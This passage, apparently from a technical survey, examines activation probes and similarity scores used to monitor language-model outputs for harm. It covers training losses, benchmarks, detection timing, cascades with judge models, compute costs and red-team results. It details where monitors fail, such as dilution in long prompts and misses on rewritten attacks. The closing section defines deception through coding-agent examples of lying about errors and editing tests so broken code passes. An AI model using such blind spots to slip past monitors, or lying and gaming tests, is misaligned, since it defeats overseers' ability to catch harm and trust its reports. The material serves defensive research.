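$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu^-)$$

The harmless tokens shorten the difference without changing its direction, so neither the cosine nor the projection changes. In practice, a shorter difference is harder to estimate from few examples. The harmless openings of harmful responses also tend to be about dangerous subjects, so the direction partly reflects topic.

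Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, measured how much the labelling problem can matter. Their monitor, developed at Alibaba, compresses activations from an intermediate layer and updates a small memory at each token. They trained one version in the ordinary way, with one label for each whole response, and tested it on responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.843 when only the score at the last token counted. It fell to 0.509 when any token could raise an alarm, as in real streaming.

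Li and colleagues then changed the loss. They labelled the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gave the last ten the response's own label. In between, they penalised frequent changes in the score and any fall in the estimated risk. Streaming F1 rose to 0.833, almost as high as the F1 at the last token.

This solution assumes that a response starts out harmless and, once harmful, stays harmful. The first assumption fails when an answer opens with a dangerous instruction, although a ten-token delay would often be tolerable. The second suits a monitor that stops generation at the first alarm.

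### Giving more weight to suspicious passages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't assume anything about where the harm starts. It makes two changes to ordinary training. The first is to score each position by $\bar{z}_t$, the sliding mean of the last 16 logits. The second is to weight each position by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\kappa}}$$

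The weights add up to 1 within each response. The temperature $\kappa$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very high temperature gives every position the same weight, and a temperature near zero puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

Two invented responses, each with 100 positions, illustrate the effect. The averaged logit is 3 where the probe classifies the text as harmful and −3 everywhere else.

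| Response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: first half scored harmless, second half harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless: 10 positions scored harmful | 0.35 | 2.98 |

The probe behaves correctly in the first response and raises a false alarm in the second, yet equal weights penalise the first more than four times as heavily. Softmax weights give a harmful-looking position about 400 times the weight of a harmless-looking one, so the harmless opening counts for almost nothing and most of the weight falls on the false alarm. If the probe scores a whole harmful response at −3, the loss stays at about 3, so training still corrects the miss.

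At run time, Anthropic replaces the sliding mean with an exponential moving average. In its tests, each of the two training changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Two losses based on the highest score so far did worse. Much longer averaging windows also reduced performance.

The *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests used only Anthropic's models and data. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, compares several losses using the same training data, probe design and model, Ling-3.0-flash. Ant Group reproduced the *Constitutional Classifiers++* and *Kelp* losses itself. The token-level AUROC below measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless tokens, averaged over three test sets. The F1 scores measure classification of whole responses, averaged over eight test sets.

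| Training loss | Token-level AUROC | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.9228 | 0.8535 |
| *Kelp* | 0.9193 | 0.8630 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.9478 | 0.8652 |
| SingProbe | 0.9481 | 0.8728 |

SingProbe's loss also gives more weight to suspicious tokens, but only once the probe's predictions have started to differ. Before that, high scores are mostly random, and giving them more weight could amplify the noise. At token level, its advantage over the Anthropic loss is a negligible 0.0003. Compared with equal weighting, favouring suspicious tokens raised AUROC by about 2.5 points without any token-level labels.

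### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

Ant Group built SingStreamBench to test detection timing on responses that don't turn harmful immediately. The benchmark has 210 manually verified examples, and a larger version has 2,428. Some examples are refusals of harmful requests. In others, a long harmless explanation comes before the harmful part, or one dangerous question appears among several innocent ones. For each harmful response, the benchmark marks the sentence at which the text so far becomes unsafe.

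On the 210 SingStreamBench examples, SingProbe with Ling-3.0-flash had a token-level AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.890 for the best version of the streaming guard Qwen3Guard-Stream. On FineHarm, an older dataset with token-level labels, the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream matched SingProbe at 0.955. SingProbe may have a larger advantage on SingStreamBench because that benchmark tests timing better, or because Ant Group designed both the benchmark and the probe. The averages also combine all types of example, so they don't show how often refusals raised the probe's score.

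SingProbe's training data should help with refusals, though, because they include harmless responses to harmful requests, as in *AERIC*. The data also include harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, written with similar vocabulary.

Ant Group also tested whether the score can predict harm. It took 500 harmless answer openings, recorded the score at the last token of each and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest. However, the requests were often harmful, because 350 of the 500 openings came from unsafe examples. The score may therefore have reflected the request rather than where the answer was heading.

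Results were less consistent when the models wrote their answers freely. With Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe had an average F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.596 for the best of three other detectors. With the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe came last of the four at 0.473. These numbers are rough because the reference labels came from a majority vote of the other three detectors, but they suggest a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the model that supplies its activations. Ant Group has released probes for 29 open models, and an operator would need to test the one for its own model.

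### How much several layers help

Anthropic tested its probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. When the probe used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every version that used fewer layers did worse.

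Ant Group found a much smaller effect from adding layers. SingProbe's AUROC on whole responses was 0.9648 with one layer and 0.9677 with three, and hardly changed with eight. The two results may both hold, because AUROC covers all thresholds and mostly reflects ordinary cases, whereas Anthropic counted misses on deliberate attacks at one very strict threshold. As the previous section described, different disguises can hide a harmful prompt from different layers, so using all layers should matter most against attackers.

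At the same 0.1% refusal rate, the all-layer probe stopped more attacks than a small separate classifier and almost as many as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Similarity scores have the same weakness with sensitive subjects, and training reduces it only to the extent that the examples cover such requests.

Anthropic trained the probe to reproduce the probabilities given by an expensive classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well. Few other developers have a comparable classifier or dataset.

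### Anthropic's complete system

In the final system, the probe scores the exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score is therefore still used after escalation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* supports this choice by showing that the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks by danger than two separate classifiers did. Because the probe and the classifier make different errors, averaging their scores is more accurate than using either alone.

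Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored real conversations without blocking them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons.

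| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. The new system uses about one-eighth as much compute as the two-classifier cascade and about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in a 2025 paper on the original system. In the newer measurements above, two of the earlier systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

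Even so, a refusal rate of 0.05% is very low. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate per query can't be much higher than that. Matching this rate would be very hard with a single score that stopped every flagged answer.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But at the two-classifier cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be chance. At the oldest system's rate, the expected number would be about 3.7, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the rewards before testing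 the last two systems.

Commercial vendors' results are harder to check. Press reports from October 2026 differ on how well monitors from Goodfire, an interpretability company, performed. The reported figures, all vendor claims, are 93% or 94% of bad sessions caught and 5.5% or 8.7% of safe sessions wrongly flagged. If one session in 1,000 were bad, the lower false positive rate would produce about 59 false alarms for each correct one, and the higher rate about 93.

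### When the text gets much longer

A trained probe can fail when new text differs from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes scored only the prompts given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the text it generated.

Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and also tested on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The probes differed mainly in how they combined token scores.

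| How the probe combined token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Sum of the highest scores | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest weighted average in a short window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

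The averages failed because long prompts dilute the signal. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 500-token request for help with an attack contributes less than 0.06% of a plain average. Attention weighting, in which the probe learns how much each token should count, reduces the dilution but doesn't eliminate it, because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up.

Taking a maximum avoids dilution but lets false alarms accumulate. For example, the moving average in the second row flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It is a linear score smoothed over time, much like the monitors in earlier sections.

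The best design in the table combines both ideas. For each window of $w = 10$ tokens, it averages the token scores $v_j$ using learned weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The final score is the highest window average. Attention still gives little weight to unimportant tokens, and text outside the window can't dilute the score. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower error of 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute.

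The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can have a low error and still miss many attacks. The short-window probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked to classify each prompt. In their results table, Kramár and colleagues report an error of 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both lower than any probe's, although they also write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models.

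Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. The probe cleared prompts with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores and passed the rest to the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide and the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic's system instead sends everything with a high score to the second stage. This takes more compute but protects users when the probe gives harmless content a very high score.

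Long responses would dilute an average just as long prompts do. The other results may apply less well to generated text, because it differs from prompts and an alarm has to come before the text is complete. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether their probes could flag an answer partway through.

### Several named signals instead of one score

A more accurate probe still gives the operator a single number with no explanation. Two other systems divide the score into parts that people can interpret.

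Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as violence. They take labelled safe and unsafe samples, record each feature's highest value in each sample, and compute

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

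where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest $s_j$. At each token, the risk score is the sum of these features' values, each multiplied by its $s_j$.

This is a difference of means, standardised and applied to features instead of raw activations. The method is "training-free" in that no classifier learns from the safety labels, and it needs only one label per sample. But it requires a trained autoencoder, and the main experiments use activations from Qwen3Guard-8B, a separate guard model that must also process the text. When Fang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, F1 was still between 80% and 85% with middle or late layers, so a similar monitor might work inside the model that writes the answer.

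*NExT-Guard* had an average F1 of 84.3% on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0% for the best trained streaming guard. The whole advantage came from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and no other system exceeded 63.7%. On BeaverTails, it trailed the best streaming guard by 3.4 points. The other systems' low scores on SafeRLHF are puzzling because *SingProbe Technical Report* gives the 8B version of Qwen3Guard an F1 of 90% to 93% on PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas Fang and colleagues give it 63.2%. The two teams may have used different samples or label definitions. The results show that a fixed, interpretable score can compete with trained guards, but not that it is generally better.

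*GAVEL* breaks harmful behaviour into elements such as making a threat, pretending to be human or asking for personal information. For each element, developers collect hundreds of short example sentences and ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element. They record attention outputs from several layers and train one classifier to recognise all the elements, including when several occur at the same token. In an ablation, attention outputs gave an average detection rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for feed-forward outputs.

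An operator then writes rules in ordinary logic. A rule against phishing could require that the model is creating content and telling someone to click on something or hand over personal information. Either element alone would be harmless in many conversations. If each were wrongly detected in 10% of harmless conversations, and the errors were independent, a rule requiring both would raise a false alarm in 1% of them. In practice, related topics would probably make the errors coincide more often.

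Any single score is limited because harm doesn't lie in one direction, as the near-zero cosine between harmful content and unsafe tool use showed. Rules address this weakness. Reviewers can also see which elements set off the alarm, and an operator can change a policy without retraining the classifier if the necessary elements already exist. However, in *GAVEL*'s experiments, elements usually counted wherever they appeared in the conversation, so two unrelated passages in a long session could together satisfy a rule. A shorter window would reduce that risk but might miss harm that develops slowly.

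### When a fixed similarity score is the better choice

With few labelled examples, a probe with 147,456 weights can fit all of them perfectly, including their accidental features. A difference of means is harder to overfit because each entry is only an average. If activations vary by a standard deviation $s$ in each of $k$ independent dimensions, and the true centres are a distance $\delta$ apart, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

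$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2ks^2}{n\delta^2}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in each set. For $k = 100$ and $\delta = 2s$, 50 examples per set give a cosine of about 0.71, and 500 give about 0.95. A few hundred well-matched pairs can therefore be enough for a useful reference. The formula covers only random error, not a difference in topic between the two sets.

A similarity score is also quick to set up. A developer can add a new kind of harm by averaging a new set of activations, without choosing a loss, a temperature or a learning rate. Averaging the same activations gives the same result every time, whereas a probe's accuracy can depend on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its test error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median version's.

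A fixed direction is also easier to inspect. If a monitor flags a harmless chemistry lesson, the developer can look through the two sets of examples for the difference that caused the flag, correct the sets and recompute the averages within minutes. The cause is harder to trace with a non-linear probe that uses several layers.

These advantages make a similarity score a sensible choice for early research, for a newly discovered risk or as the first stage of a cascade. Once an operator has thousands of labelled responses, a trained probe is worth the effort, particularly if the monitor will block answers or face deliberate attacks. The operator should still compare the probe with a difference of means built from the same data, testing both on subjects and text lengths absent from that data.

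## Latency, compute and memory costs

A fixed similarity score and a linear probe use almost the same resources, because both multiply each activation by a stored list of numbers. The overhead of monitoring comes from arithmetic, moving data, waiting for a decision, and any slower check that follows an alarm. The arithmetic is negligible, but a badly built monitor can more than double the time a model takes per token.

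### Arithmetic

Computing one cosine per token adds about one millionth to the compute an 8-billion-parameter model uses to generate text. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the monitor needs the activation's length and its dot product with the reference. Each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 16,000 operations. The monitor can compute the reference's length once, in advance. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion operations.

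More elaborate scores also take little compute. The table gives rough counts for the same model, assuming 36 layers and leaving out the model's attention to earlier tokens.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| One cosine | 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Linear probe on all 36 layers | 295,000 | 0.002% |
| TrajGuard's score, eight layers reduced to 64 numbers each | 4.3 million | 0.03% |
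| One Mahalanobis distance in all 4,096 dimensions | 34 million | 0.2% |
| Guard model of the same size | 16 billion | 100% |

A guard model also has to process the prompt, which is often much longer than the answer. In a post on making its classifiers more efficient, Anthropic notes that input tokens make up the vast majority of tokens processed. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024, an 8-billion-parameter guard would need about 147 trillion operations, compared with 17 million for computing one cosine per answer token.

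### Moving data

Elapsed time depends much more on how fast the hardware can move data than on how fast it can do arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, 8 billion parameters occupy 16 GB, and the GPU has to read nearly all of them to produce one token. If a GPU can read 1,000 GB per second and perform 100 trillion operations per second, reading the parameters takes 16 ms and the arithmetic takes 0.16 ms, so with a single user its arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time.

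Serving software uses that idle capacity by generating tokens for many users together, reading each parameter once for all of them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying that a provider ran the model it advertised, gives speeds for Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, a widely used serving program. vLLM produced 356 tokens per second with one request at a time and 8,468 with 32. With 32 requests, each decoding step therefore took 3.8 ms instead of 2.8 ms, but produced 32 times as many tokens.

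A monitor can slow text generation far more by interrupting it than by adding arithmetic. Each decoding step consists of many short GPU programs called kernels. *Foundry* (2026) explains that launching them one by one from the CPU can take a significant fraction of the total time. Serving software therefore records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single launch. The simplest way to read an activation is with a Python function that runs whenever a layer finishes. That function runs on the CPU, so the GPU may have to wait for it, and the software may have to abandon the recorded graph.

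An early version of the verification system in *FlashProve-Next* copied 0.82 MB per token to the computer's main memory and stopped until each copy had finished. Throughput fell by 53% to 85%, mostly because of this copying. Transferring 0.82 MB over a link that moves 25 GB per second takes about 0.03 ms. With one request at a time, even a 53% fall adds about 3 ms per token, roughly 100 times as long. The system therefore seems to have spent most of the extra time waiting rather than transferring data.

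If the GPU computes the similarity score, a safety monitor only has to copy the score off the GPU, not the activation. In Qwen3-0.6B, one layer's activation for one token takes up 2 KB, and a score takes up 4 bytes.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds this kind of monitoring into vLLM. The system compiles monitors into the model's own CUDA graph, and its library includes a cosine-similarity kernel. In one example, the kernel compares the activation at layer 12 with a reference and writes the result to a small area of GPU memory. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, another kernel adds a refusal direction at layers 15 to 23 during the same token's forward pass. The decision is made on the GPU, so generation doesn't have to wait for the CPU. Blum and colleagues tested ten applications on four models and report negligible overhead, up to two orders of magnitude lower than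 that of existing frameworks. Operators can switch a monitor on or off for each request, and a monitor that is off adds no measurable overhead.

Some operators need to export whole activations, for example to run several experimental monitors on another machine. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that copies activations into a separate GPU buffer and transfers them in the background. The method slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8% and online serving under moderate load by about 6% on average.

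If the model produces activations faster than the link can transfer them, the operator must either slow generation or skip monitoring for some requests. Skipping requests may suit research, but it leaves those responses unmonitored when traffic is heaviest.

The effects of monitoring also depend on which activations the monitor reads. In tests by Yu and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, reading the vectors between layers left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Reading the attention queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed the output slightly, because the compiler could no longer merge certain operations. Attention scores were unavailable without a modified kernel, since fast attention kernels never write them to the GPU's main memory. A similarity score computed on the vectors between layers avoids both problems.

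### A probe, a guard model and a design between them

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three ways of checking Qwen3-0.6B as it generates text. The first was SingProbe, the trained probe from the previous section, and the second was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model the same size as the generator. The third was their own design, ToRA (Tandem of low-Rank Adapters), which runs a slightly modified copy of the model's upper half alongside the original.

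ToRA works as follows:

1. The lower 14 of the model's 28 layers process the current token once, as usual.
2. Halfway up, ToRA duplicates the token's vector. One copy continues towards the next token and the other towards a safety score.
3. Both copies pass through the upper layers and use the same weights, but the safety copy also receives a small trained correction in each feed-forward step.
4. In the attention steps, the safety copy uses the keys and values that the model has already stored for earlier tokens, so it needs no cache of its own.
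5. At the top, a small classifier converts the safety copy into a score.

For a weight matrix $W$ and input $x$, the correction in step 3 is the second term of

$$y = Wx + s\,B(Ax)$$

Here $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers, $B$ expands them, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Reading $A$ and $B$ adds about 1% to the memory traffic for $W$. Custom kernels load each block of $W$ once and apply it to both copies.

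The researchers measured speed on one RTX A6000 GPU with one user at a time and 2,000 tokens of context. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of 1,703 safe validation responses raised an alarm, or at most 1% in a stricter test.

| Checker | Added time per token | Added memory at 8,000 tokens | Unsafe responses detected, 5% limit | Unsafe responses detected, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 1.6% | 6 MiB | 71.8% | 48.5% |
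| ToRA | 3.5% | 9 MiB | 83.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB | 84.7% | 61.0% |

The model alone took about 3 ms per token, or 1.5 seconds for a 500-token answer. SingProbe added about 24 ms to that answer, ToRA about 53 ms and the guard model about 1.3 seconds. On these figures, ToRA is a good compromise for a single user because it detects nearly as much as the guard model and adds only about 4% as much delay.

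The gap in detection rate between ToRA and SingProbe is probably smaller than it looks. When Zibakhsh and colleagues applied the 5% thresholds to safe responses from another collection, SingProbe flagged 4.8% of them, ToRA 8.3% and the guard 8.6%. SingProbe therefore had a lower false positive rate on new text, which may also have reduced its detection rate. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe ranked responses best, with an AUROC of 0.986 against 0.928 for ToRA. The researchers point out that the same language model labelled both SingStreamBench and SingProbe's training data.

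A separate experiment gives better evidence that modifying the upper layers helps. An ordinary probe trained on the unmodified activations, with the same data and labels as ToRA, reached an F1 of 72.5% on whole responses, compared with 81.5% for ToRA. A similarity score also relies on unmodified activations, so the same limitation should apply to it.

ToRA adds little latency only when the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. With 4,000 tokens of context, it needs 41% more arithmetic than the model alone, which a GPU serving one user can easily handle. On the hypothetical GPU above, an 8-billion-parameter model serving 100 users would need about 16 ms of arithmetic per step, as long as it takes to read the parameters. With 100 or more users, 41% more arithmetic could therefore mean up to 41% more time. Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once, uses the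 same spare capacity. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They tested accuracy only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but they also measured latency on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where ToRA added a similar 2.8% to 3.3% per token.

The guard's 85.9% latency overhead was measured with a generator of equal size, so the figure doesn't apply to other systems. The guard added about 2.6 ms per token. With a larger model that takes 30 ms per token, the same guard would add about 9%, or possibly no noticeable delay if it ran on a separate GPU.

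Ant Group measured an even lower overhead for SingProbe in its own tests. On Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% with one request and 0.45% with 32 simultaneous requests (*SingProbe Technical Report*). These figures are compatible with the 1.6% that Zibakhsh and colleagues measured. They found that SingProbe added 46 to 48 microseconds per token, which is 1.6% of a 3 ms step but only 0.5% of a 10 ms step, and a larger model usually takes longer per step. Ant Group's result is also more relevant to a busy server, since the overhead stayed below 0.5% as the number of requests rose.

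### What escalation costs

*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post on LessWrong, reports promising results with probes as the first layer of monitoring, since running a language-model classifier on every interaction is expensive. With escalation, the average delay per response is

$$\text{delay} = c_{\text{score}} + q\, c_{\text{judge}}$$

where $c_{\text{score}}$ and $c_{\text{judge}}$ are the times for scoring the response and for one judge call, and $q$ is the average number of judge calls per response.

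For TrajGuard, the monitor that pauses generation and consults a judge model after an alarm, Liu and colleagues report these additions on harmless prompts with Vicuna-7B:

| Version | Added time per response |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 750.2 ms |
| Score followed by judge | 189.9 ms |

Using the score to decide when to call the judge cut the delay by about three-quarters. Almost all of the remaining delay comes from the judge, which ran 0.29 times per response on average, so each call must have taken roughly 660 ms. Most readers would notice no delay, but others would wait more than half a second in the middle of an answer. At the reported call rates, the average delay would be about 40 ms for ordinary Alpaca instructions and 310 ms for the sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest.

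Elsewhere, the paper gives TrajGuard's overhead as 5.2 ms per token, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The figure can't describe the score alone, which took less than 5.2 ms for a whole response. If it describes the complete system, 189.9 ms per response implies an average response of only 37 tokens. At that rate, a response at the 128-token limit would take an extra 666 ms.

The judge timings allow a rough check of the overhead per token. If each call took about 660 ms, the version that called the judge every 40 tokens must have called it an average of 1.1 times per response. Answers would then have averaged between 46 and 85 tokens, which gives an overhead of 2 to 4 ms per token. A different way of averaging might explain the remaining discrepancy, but the paper doesn't describe one. It also lists 42.8 ms per token for Qwen3Guard, which checked only the prompt. Over 128 tokens,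 that would be 5.5 seconds for a single check.

The per-response figures are more useful, but the 0.8 ms also looks too low. Spread over 128 tokens, it is about 6 microseconds per token, compared with at least 46 for SingProbe in a heavily optimised system. This is possibly because the version without the judge wrongly stopped 18.4% of answers. If the 0.8 ms came from comparing total running times, those shortened answers would have hidden some of the time the monitor added.

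### Holding text back

If the system always holds back the latest 16 tokens and the model takes 20 ms per token, the first word appears 16 × 20 = 320 ms later. After that, the text appears at its normal speed. When the answer is complete, the system can release the last 16 tokens together, so the full answer arrives almost as early as it would without holding tokens back.

The buffer has to cover the detection delay. In the comparison above, the median delay with the 5% limit was 5 tokens for ToRA and 7 for the other two checkers. With the 1% limit, it rose to about 8 for ToRA, 12 for SingProbe and 17 for the guard. A 16-token buffer would therefore usually be long enough for ToRA and SingProbe. But the median doesn't show how long slow detections take, and no buffer helps with responses that the checker never flags. TrajGuard needed 86 tokens on average to detect DeepInception, and a buffer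 that long would delay the first word by 1.7 seconds.

The operator must also decide whether generation waits for each check. With a blocking check, the model produces no further tokens until the result is ready. With an asynchronous check, it continues in the meantime. If a judge takes 660 ms and the model takes 20 ms per token, an asynchronous judge delivers its decision 33 tokens late. The buffer must then hold at least

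$$B = D + \frac{c}{t}$$

tokens, where $D$ is the detection delay, $c$ is the time for the check and $t$ is the time per token. For $D = 10$, that is 43 tokens, and every reader waits an extra 0.86 seconds for the first word.

It is better to pause the display after an alarm but let the model continue generating. The buffer then has to cover only the 10-token detection delay, so each reader waits an extra 200 ms. If the judge clears the response, the system can display the accumulated text, and the reader loses little or no time overall. If the judge finds harm, the operator has wasted the computation for 33 tokens.

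Without a buffer, an asynchronous check may finish too late to protect the reader. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) note the same weakness in checks of finished answers. An asynchronous check is still adequate for logging. If an agent is about to delete files or send money, the operator should block the action until the check is complete. The delay matters less in this case because nobody is reading the command word by word.

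When the similarity score is computed inside the CUDA graph, it is ready before the software picks the token, so this choice matters only for the judge and not for the first stage.

### Storing scores and activations

An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision occupies about 8 KB per token per layer. Storing activations for one million tokens therefore takes about 8 GB for one layer and 295 GB for all 36 layers of a model like Qwen3-8B.

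| What the operator keeps | Storage per million tokens |
|---|---|
| One score per token, 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| One layer reduced to 64 numbers | 128 MB |
| One layer's full activations | 8 GB |
| All 36 layers | 295 GB |

The monitor needs little memory while it runs. A reference vector takes up 8 KB, and an exponential moving average needs one number per response. Even TrajGuard's three-token average over eight layers requires only about 200 KB per response. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions would take up about 67 MB per layer at 32-bit precision, which is another reason to reduce the activations to 64 numbers first.

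Operators might keep activations to test a new reference on old traffic, which they can't do with stored scores. But keeping the text and recomputing the activations may be cheaper. For an 8-billion-parameter model, processing a million tokens takes about 16 quadrillion operations, or 160 seconds on the hypothetical GPU at full speed. A real system would be slower, but would probably still take only minutes. To recompute the activations, the operator must keep the exact model version and the complete prompts.

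Stored activations are also a privacy risk. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that they may encode sensitive information from prompts, and recommends access controls and limited retention. Storing activations instead of text therefore doesn't make the records anonymous. A reasonable policy would be to keep scores for all traffic, and activations only for flagged responses and a small random sample. The sample is necessary because the flagged responses don't include the cases the monitor missed.

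### What stopping early saves

Stopping a harmful response early also saves the compute needed to finish it. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) trained token-level probes that take less than a millisecond per token and can halt an unsafe answer before it is complete. A probe on a single middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard model's decisions. They describe the probes' compute overhead as orders of magnitude lower than that of guard models, and note that running a separate moderation model after generation doubles the compute used for inference.

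Most of that saving comes from not running the second model. The shortened answers themselves save very little in ordinary use. The streaming monitor in *From Judgment to Interference*, by Li and colleagues, needed on average only the first 18% of a response to classify it about as well as a check of the whole text. Stopping there would avoid 82% of the generation. But if one response in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, the saving is

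$$0.0001 \times 0.9 \times 0.82 \approx 0.007\%$$

of all generation. A false positive rate of 1% would "save" far more. If the monitor stopped those harmless answers halfway through, on average, it would avoid about 0.5% of all generation, nearly 70 times as much, at the expense of users who had asked for nothing harmful. An operator who measures savings on live traffic should therefore count only correctly stopped responses.

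Correct stops alone would offset a monitor's 0.45% slowdown of generation only if about 0.6% of responses were harmful, which is 60 times the rate in this example. A service under sustained attack might reach that rate.

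## Similarity as a sign of deceptive output

A score for deception takes no more compute than a score for harm, but it is much harder to check, because a reviewer can't tell from the words alone whether an answer is deceptive. The reviewer also needs to know what the model represented as true and what it was trying to bring about.

### Errors, lies and role-play

People use "deception" loosely for several behaviours, and a monitor's developer has to decide which of them should set off an alarm.

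| Term | Meaning | Example from a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The text disagrees with the facts, for whatever reason | It reports 40 tests when there are 41 |
| Hallucination | The model makes up a detail and presents it as fact | It recommends a function that doesn't exist |
| Lie | The model asserts something it represents as false | It reads an error message, then reports no errors |
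| Role-play | The model writes as a character, who may say false things | It writes lines for a dishonest programmer in a play |
| Reward hacking | The model earns a good score without doing the task properly | It edits the tests so that broken code passes |
| Unfaithful reasoning | The written reasoning misstates what led to the answer | It copies a remembered solution and describes working it out |

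These behaviours can occur separately. An agent that edits the tests and openly admits it has hacked its reward without lying.

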